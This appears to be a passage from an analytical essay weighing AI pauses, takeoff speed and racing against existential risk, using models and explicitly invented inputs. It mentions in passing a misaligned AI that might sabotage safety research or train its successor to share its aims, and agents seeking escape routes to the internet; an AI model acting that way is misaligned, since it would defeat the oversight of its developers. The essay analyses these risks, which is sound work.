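The loss of services is also worse than the five-year figure suggests. Under the stricter plan, customers get nothing for 30 months, and the figure is low only because computing power has grown so much by the end of the five years. A company that depends on sales and investment could hardly survive this without government support.

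### What the 8 percent rests on

These results depend on untested judgments. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's example and chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start of takeoff, with the usual 5 percent of chips on safety, would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Because Gan fitted the model to the forecasters' guess, its results can't confirm that guess. The modeled effect of the pause also includes everything that the forecasters' proposed regime would achieve through better monitoring and safer designs.

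Changing that one guess can reverse the answer. If a year's pause lowered the risk only to 65 percent, Gan's formulas would give a minimum of about 43 months for the same ceiling, and the government couldn't keep both promises.

The benefit of an extra year also depends on the starting risk. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. If safety research is equally productive in each case, the one-year pause that cuts a 75 percent risk to 40 percent would cut a 25 percent risk to about 10 percent, and a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent. Those are reductions of 35, 15 and 3 percentage points. People who agree about how well safety research works can therefore disagree tenfold about how much a year of it would reduce the risk.

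The plan also depends on early lessons staying useful. If what researchers learn loses half its value as models get stronger, learning first requires safety research to be more productive than Gan mainly assumes. And the plan assumes that safety research doesn't advance capability, but the AI Futures Project expects that it would. In its example, a company uses a quarter of its chips for safety research and 5 percent for capability research, and the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent used for capability research would.

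### How slowing down adds danger

A slower takeoff goes through the same steps from weaker to stronger models, but people spend longer living with each model, a drawback that simpler comparisons leave out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models in use add a hazard of 0.02 a month and that the steps to stronger models add 0.3 in total. An 18-month takeoff then has a total hazard of 0.66, which is a 48 percent chance of catastrophe. A 30-month takeoff has a total hazard of 0.9, which is a 59 percent chance. The slower takeoff lowers the risk only if safety research during it removes more than a quarter of that 0.9.

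In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, limits on computing power that stretched takeoff to 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule restricting laboratories to older models for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because it adds time near the end of takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

An early pause can be an exception. In this scenario, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing from it. The models in use at that stage are still fairly safe, and the chips that accumulate during the pause let the laboratory pass through the dangerous levels faster afterward. This overhang reduces risk only because Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, the harm from catching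 up could exceed the benefit of the pause.

For a short pause that doesn't change the later pace of development, the hazard saved per month is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the rate at which research removes later danger, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start of a full-speed takeoff, this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. One month's pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. Moving the freed research chips into safety lowers it to about 68 percent. As takeoff continues, less hazard lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous. After about month 16, an ordinary pause does net harm.

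### Late time

The AI Futures Project nevertheless wants most of the extra time late in takeoff, because going too fast is most dangerous then and researchers would have smarter AI to study and to use as assistants. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues, like Hadshar and Lintz, that older models help less in keeping new ones safe when each model is far more capable than the last.

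Gan examines the timing of a year-long pause by placing it at different points in takeoff. During the pause, the chips freed from capability research go to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge still useful by then | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
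| **Tripled** | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| **Unchanged** | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| **Tripled** | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, waiting adds three points, compared with more than forty from the pause itself.

These figures probably undervalue late pauses, because the laboratory keeps using its strongest model throughout. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, merely using the model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. A company that stopped using the model while studying it would avoid much of that danger. The AI Futures Project recommends this whenever a company catches its models doing something obviously misaligned.

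Extra time may be hard to gain late in AI development, however. Greenblatt points out that when AI does all the research, progress could be so fast that cutting the computing power used for research to a fifth or a tenth would not gain many months. In Gan's scenario, research speed varies with the square root of computing power, so a tenfold cut slows research only about threefold.

People also disagree about whether AI can do the hard parts of safety research while humans still control it. Supporters of a controlled takeoff want to build the most capable AI they can reliably control and put it to work on safety. They prefer this to a thirty-year halt partly because they expect a long agreement to collapse, as such agreements often did in their war games. Supporters of a shutdown think any AI able to solve the hard problems would already be too dangerous to trust, and that it might sabotage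 the research or train its successor to share its own aims. If they are right, a decade of human research before takeoff could be worth much more than a year of AI research during it.

### Early time

Some work has to start well before takeoff. The AI Futures Project wants companies and the government to vet auditors now, agree on what the auditors may see, and test a rule that reserves 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research whose results companies must publish. Writing the rule is simple, but finding out which results could safely stay secret requires trial and error. Preparing to check compliance with an international agreement would take longer, because engineers have to develop monitoring hardware that can withstand tampering by a government.

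The project's members agree that strict limits on AI development should begin no later than when AI fully automates coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start today. An early start would set a precedent, give regulators practice, and avoid the risk that a government waiting for the critical moment misses it or changes its mind. But it would delay the start of takeoff more than it would lengthen takeoff. This is the same tradeoff as in Christiano's half-year exchange rate, applied here to delay.

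Forethought lists other work that helps only if AI takes longer to arrive. High school students need years to become researchers, politicians who start in junior offices need years to reach influential ones, and a strong community of safety researchers in China would take a long time to build. The effective altruism movement, which has brought many people and a lot of money to AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

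Delaying superintelligence could make it less safe in some respects. Today's models learn from human writing and acquire a detailed understanding of human values, which may make them easier to align than AI trained from scratch to win strategy games. Developers will probably use the present methods if superintelligence comes soon, but a long delay gives them time to switch to less safe ones. Forethought still thinks the risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

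### Why leverage is a different question

Forethought's note is mainly about where people who want to reduce the risk should direct their efforts. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, it asks about *leverage*, meaning how much good an extra effort would do if that date turned out to be right. For work against AI takeover, this is

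reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

The second factor varies because humanity can avoid a takeover and still end up with a bad future. Two of the researchers estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, leaders with bad values, and failures of collective judgment. Both rated the 2035 scenario best. Rapid change makes a seizure of power more likely in the 2027 scenario, and China is more likely to dominate in the 2045 scenario. By their figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario or 1.6 to 1.9 points in the 2045 scenario.

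They conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably achieve the most if AI arrives soon, because few others would have time to help. Money achieves more if AI arrives around 2035, since new organizations can't use tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work on improving the future in other ways achieves the most if AI is at least ten years away. The researchers call many of their numbers guesses and say that on another day they might easily have ranked the dates differently.

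High leverage on short timelines is not a reason to hasten AI. A firefighter can do more good in a burning house than in one with a working smoke alarm, but the second house is safer. People have so much leverage on short timelines partly because so much risk would remain for them to reduce.

The three scenarios also don't show what a deliberate delay would achieve. Forethought, like Cotra, expects longer timelines to go with a slower takeoff, partly because the same obstacles would cause both. A government that delays AI by a year doesn't make the research any harder, so the takeoff might not be any slower.

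### What AI contributed to safety work in 2026

The value of extra time late in AI development depends on how much of this work AI can do, and there is a little evidence about that. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, its agents found security flaws for its engineers to fix. A year contains 33 such periods, but later ones would probably achieve less as the easily found flaws ran out. No one can convert the fixes into a change in the chance of a takeover, which is an input to Gan's model.

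AI is well suited to looking for escape routes because it is easy to tell whether an agent has reached the internet. AI has done worse at safety work that requires more judgment, such as designing evaluations for METR. If this difference lasts, AI will speed up the search for security holes long before it can help decide whether a system has the aims its developers intended. Researchers would still have to judge a system's aims at human speed, and a shorter takeoff would leave them less time to do it.

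## The arguments in one calculation

People state their guesses about safety work in percentage points of existential risk, and most of the arguments for haste can be stated in the same unit. The calculation below estimates how many points of risk someone adds by moving present AI progress ahead by one year. A negative total means that haste reduces the risk.

### Building the sum

Moving AI ahead by a year takes away a year of safety work at today's stage. If faster progress now slows progress later, people regain *b* years close to superintelligence, which then arrives 1 − *b* years sooner. Let *s* be the points of AI risk that a year of safety work removes now, and *w* the worth of a late year relative to a present one. The lost year adds *s* points and the regained time removes *s* × *w* × *b*, which leaves

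*s*(1 − *wb*).

This is Christiano's exchange rate expressed as risk. If *wb* is above 1, haste adds to safety instead of reducing it.

An earlier superintelligence also shortens humanity's exposure to other dangers. If these add *h* points a year and AI would on average remove a share *f* of them, haste saves (1 − *b*)*hf* points. Haste may also change who gets there first. If it lowers the chance that a more dangerous developer or state wins by *p*, and that winner would bring *d* more points of risk, haste saves *pd*. The whole sum is

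*s*(1 − *wb*) − (1 − *b*)*hf* − *pd*.

When *b* and *p* are zero, only *s* − *hf* remains, which is essentially the comparison McAleese made in 2022. The values below are illustrative:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, AI risk removed by a year of safety work now | 1 point | McAleese's guess |
| *b*, years regained later | 0.25 | Half of Christiano's guess |
| *w*, worth of a late year relative to one now | 2 | Christiano's break-even example |
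| *h*, yearly risk from other dangers | 0.08 points | Ord's estimates |
| *f*, share of that risk AI would remove | 0.8 | Invented |
| *p*, fall in the chance that a more dangerous party wins | 5% | Invented |
| *d*, extra risk if it does | 10 points | Invented |

The lost safety work adds 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 percentage points of existential risk. The shorter exposure to other dangers subtracts 0.75 × 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.048 points, and the better chance against rivals subtracts 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The total is about −0.05, so haste lowers the risk by about one chance in 2,000, which is effectively zero with inputs this rough.

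### What changes the sign

Small changes to the inputs move the total much further than that. Each row below changes only what it names:

| Case | Safety work | Other dangers | Rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustrative inputs** | +0.50 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| **Safety work removes 5 points a year** | +2.50 | −0.05 | −0.50 | +1.95 |
| **Six months regained later** | 0 | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.53 |
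| **No time regained later** | +1.00 | −0.06 | −0.50 | +0.44 |
| **Haste provokes the rival (*p* = −5%)** | +0.50 | −0.05 | +0.50 | +0.95 |
| **Haste provokes the rival, and safety work removes 5 points a year** | +2.50 | −0.05 | +0.50 | +2.95 |

The last two rows follow from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies this to China, which doesn't yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. An American sprint might persuade China to try, and the United States might not win. If the sprint raises the chance of a Chinese victory by five percentage points, the rivalry argument counts as much against haste as it previously counted in favor.

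The same paper warns that a race could make war more likely. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons in order to react faster, much as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated such decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each overestimate their chances of winning a war. Forecasters put the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills more than ten million people at about 0.24 percent. If haste doubled this chance for five years, and such a war raised the existential risk from AI by ten percentage points, haste would add 0.12 percentage points of existential risk. That is more than twice the risk it would remove by shortening exposure to other dangers.

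The next table gives the value of each input at which haste does not change the risk, with the other inputs held fixed. The right-hand column recalculates these values assuming that a year of safety work lowers the risk by five points.

| Input | Haste lowers risk if the input is | Break-even, *s* = 1 | Break-even, *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Lower | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| *b* | Higher | 0.23 years | 0.45 years |
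| *w* | Higher | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| *h* | Higher | 0 | 3.3 points a year |
| *f* | Higher | 0 | No possible value |
| *p* | Higher | 4.5% | 25% |
| *d* | Higher | 9 points | 49 points |

The sign of the total depends mostly on the value of safety work, the time regained and the effect on rivals. Other existential risks have little effect on it. Doubling *h* changes the total by only 0.05 points, and if *s* is 5, these risks would have to be about forty times as large as Ord thinks to justify haste. They determine the sign in the illustrative case only because the safety and rivalry terms happen to cancel exactly.

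### How the arguments affect one another

Someone who accepts several arguments for haste can't add up their full benefits, because some of those benefits reduce others. The more time people regain during takeoff, the less haste brings forward the arrival of superintelligence. If they regained the whole year, superintelligence would arrive on its original date, and haste would save nobody from a pandemic or a nuclear war before then.

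Regained time also weakens the argument from rivalry. If, as a rough estimate, half of China's speed comes from following the leader, moving American AI ahead by a year would widen the lead by about six months. If three of those twelve months are regained before superintelligence, the lead at that point grows by only about four and a half months. If *p* shrinks in the same proportion, regaining six months instead of three gives a total of −0.37, rather than the −0.53 in the table of cases.

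The regained months may be unusually dangerous. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because AI could spread new weapons before new medicines got through clinical trials. If other existential dangers are *k* times as large during takeoff as they are now, haste saves *hf*(1 − *kb*) points instead of *hf*(1 − *b*). When *b* is 0.25, a fourfold increase in those dangers reduces the saving to zero.

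The share *f* also can't be higher than the chance that AI turns out well, because an AI that causes a catastrophe protects nobody from other dangers. McAleese thinks superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk. Someone who agrees should use at most 0.5 for a system that dangerous. Using 0.5 instead of 0.8 lowers the saving from 0.048 to 0.03 points. A value of 0.8 suits only people who put the risk from AI at 20 percent or less.

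#### Whether it is already late

A late year removes *s* × *w* points of risk, so raising *s* from 1 to 5 while *w* stays at 2 increases the worth of a late year from two points to ten. If a late year were worth two points whatever the present year was worth, the case against haste with *s* = 5 would be stronger, with a total of about +3.95.

Gan's race model shows how much an extra year during takeoff could be worth. When a shared limit on capability research stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 percent, so the extra year is worth 28 points. Suppose that haste loses a year today, still worth only one point, and adds three months to takeoff. The safety term is then 1 − 0.25 × 28 = −6, so haste lowers the risk by six points before we count rivals and other dangers. But if takeoff is about to begin, the present year is worth about 28 points,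 so losing it and regaining three months raises the risk by about 21 points.

The result therefore depends most on how close dangerous AI is. These figures use the scenario's 75 percent risk, but the sign would also reverse with a lower risk.

Late time isn't always valuable, either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that slower research adds state risk without lowering step risk. If safety research achieved very little, *w* could therefore be negative, and regained time would be a further reason against haste.

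The benefit of safety work also depends on how companies respond to it. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their speed. But they feel safer and race faster, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Companies also race faster when safety research becomes less productive, because they then gain less by waiting. A value of *s* based on what researchers could achieve at a fixed speed may therefore be wrong if companies adjust their speed.

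#### Whether the winner spends its lead

A lead doesn't make AI safer by itself. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible plans by how much political support they would have and how much time they would leave for safety. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years, the U.S. government could secure one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. With hardly any support, a small team inside a company would have to work with limited computing power.

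With the illustrative inputs, a late year of safety work removes two points of risk, so a six-month lead spent entirely on safety removes one point. If that were the only difference between the two possible winners, *d* would be 1 instead of 10, and haste would add about 0.4 points of risk. For *d* to be 10, the rival has to be much more careless in other ways, such as ignoring failed tests or monitoring its models poorly. If the leader is just as careless and spends none of its lead on safety, *d* is zero and haste adds 0.45 points.

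Another way to check *d* is to convert it into time. The LessWrong commenter valued an Anthropic victory at about two years of delay. If *s* = 1, that makes *d* two points, and haste adds 0.35 points of risk. To justify a *d* of ten points with the same *s*, the careful developer's victory would have to be worth ten years of safety work at the present rate.

Early spending could also affect who builds superintelligence first. McAleese worries that cheap, powerful hardware would let small teams build it without any safety staff, and that inspectors would have trouble finding them all. If large, visible companies buy the newest hardware early, one of them is more likely to be first. This would increase *p*, but McAleese cautions that the lost time could easily outweigh the benefit. He would prefer slower hardware progress, which would keep small teams from building superintelligence without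 losing that time.

### Adding the lives of people now living

The sum so far ignores everyone who dies of ordinary causes while waiting for superintelligence. A reader who takes the person-affecting view should subtract another term,

(1 − *b*)*mg*,

where *m* is the percentage of people who die each year and *g* is the share of those deaths that AI would on average prevent. The two kinds of loss fit the same scale because someone who dies a year before a successful launch loses about as many years of life as someone killed by a failed one. One point of extinction risk therefore counts as much as the deaths of 1 percent of the population.

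About 0.78 percent of the world's people die each year. If *g* is 0.8, arriving nine months sooner saves 0.75 × 0.78 × 0.8, or about 0.47 percentage points. In the illustrative case, the total falls from −0.05 to −0.52, which clearly favors haste. The break-even value of *s* rises from 1.1 to 2.0 points.

Bostrom's simple models give these deaths even more weight, because they use a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which overstates how many people will die in the next few years. At that rate, haste saves 1.5 points and the break-even value of *s* is about 4.1. At *s* = 5, haste still does harm, with a total of +0.45 instead of +1.95.

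| | Total with *s* = 1 | Total with *s* = 5 | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk only** | −0.05 | +1.95 | 1.1 |
| **With actual deaths each year** | −0.52 | +1.48 | 2.0 |
| **With Bostrom's average death rate** | −1.55 | +0.45 | 4.1 |

Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent doesn't enter this calculation because it compares launching immediately with never launching.

### Authoritarian rule short of catastrophe

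If a rival's victory led to a permanent dictatorship that destroyed humanity's prospects, this would count as an existential catastrophe and belong in *d*. A dictatorship that lasted only decades, or that dominated other countries without ending their hopes for the future, would not belong in *d*, though many people who want to race with China fear this outcome.

Roussel and colleagues model the advantage of winning separately from the cost of losing control of AI. Losing control harms both countries, and its cost can be greater than the value of a safe victory. If the model combined the advantage and the cost, it couldn't represent loss of control as worse than subordination to a rival.

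Adding domination to the sum requires judging how bad it is compared with an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a rival's victory would raise the chance of authoritarian rule by 40 percentage points. Someone who considers such rule a quarter as bad as an existential catastrophe would add ten points to *d*, bringing the total to −0.55. If they considered it a hundredth as bad, they would add only 0.4 points, and the total would barely change. The 40 points should be net of the chance that a small group uses superintelligence to seize power in the democracy if it wins.

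### Uncertainty about every input

McAleese thought that estimates within a factor of ten were good enough for his comparison. That is precise enough to compare AI with asteroids, because those risks differ by several orders of magnitude, but not for this calculation, where half a point for lost safety work nearly cancels half a point for rivals. Haste lowers the risk by 0.38 points if *s* is a third of a point, and raises it by 0.95 points if *s* is three points. Both values of *s* are well within McAleese's margin of error.

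Using the most likely value of each input can also give the wrong answer. Suppose *s* has an 80 percent chance of being 0.5 and a 20 percent chance of being 5. Haste would then probably lower the risk by about 0.3 points, but it might raise the risk by nearly 2, and on average it would add 0.15. A small chance that the rival is extremely dangerous, or that late safety work is extremely valuable, would pull the average the other way. Anyone using the sum should therefore consider how large each input could plausibly be, as well as its most likely value.

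Some of the uncertainties are also connected. If superintelligence is near, *s* is high, *w* is close to 1 and *b* is low, all of which count against haste. Averaging each input separately would mix these values with ones that make sense only if superintelligence is decades away.

The result also applies only to a one-year change in when AI arrives. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* notes that a short delay can lower humanity's chance of survival even when a much longer delay would raise it, for instance if safety research advances slowly until a breakthrough. Multiplying the total by five therefore doesn't give the effect of AI arriving five years sooner, since *s*, *w* and *p* would all change over those years.
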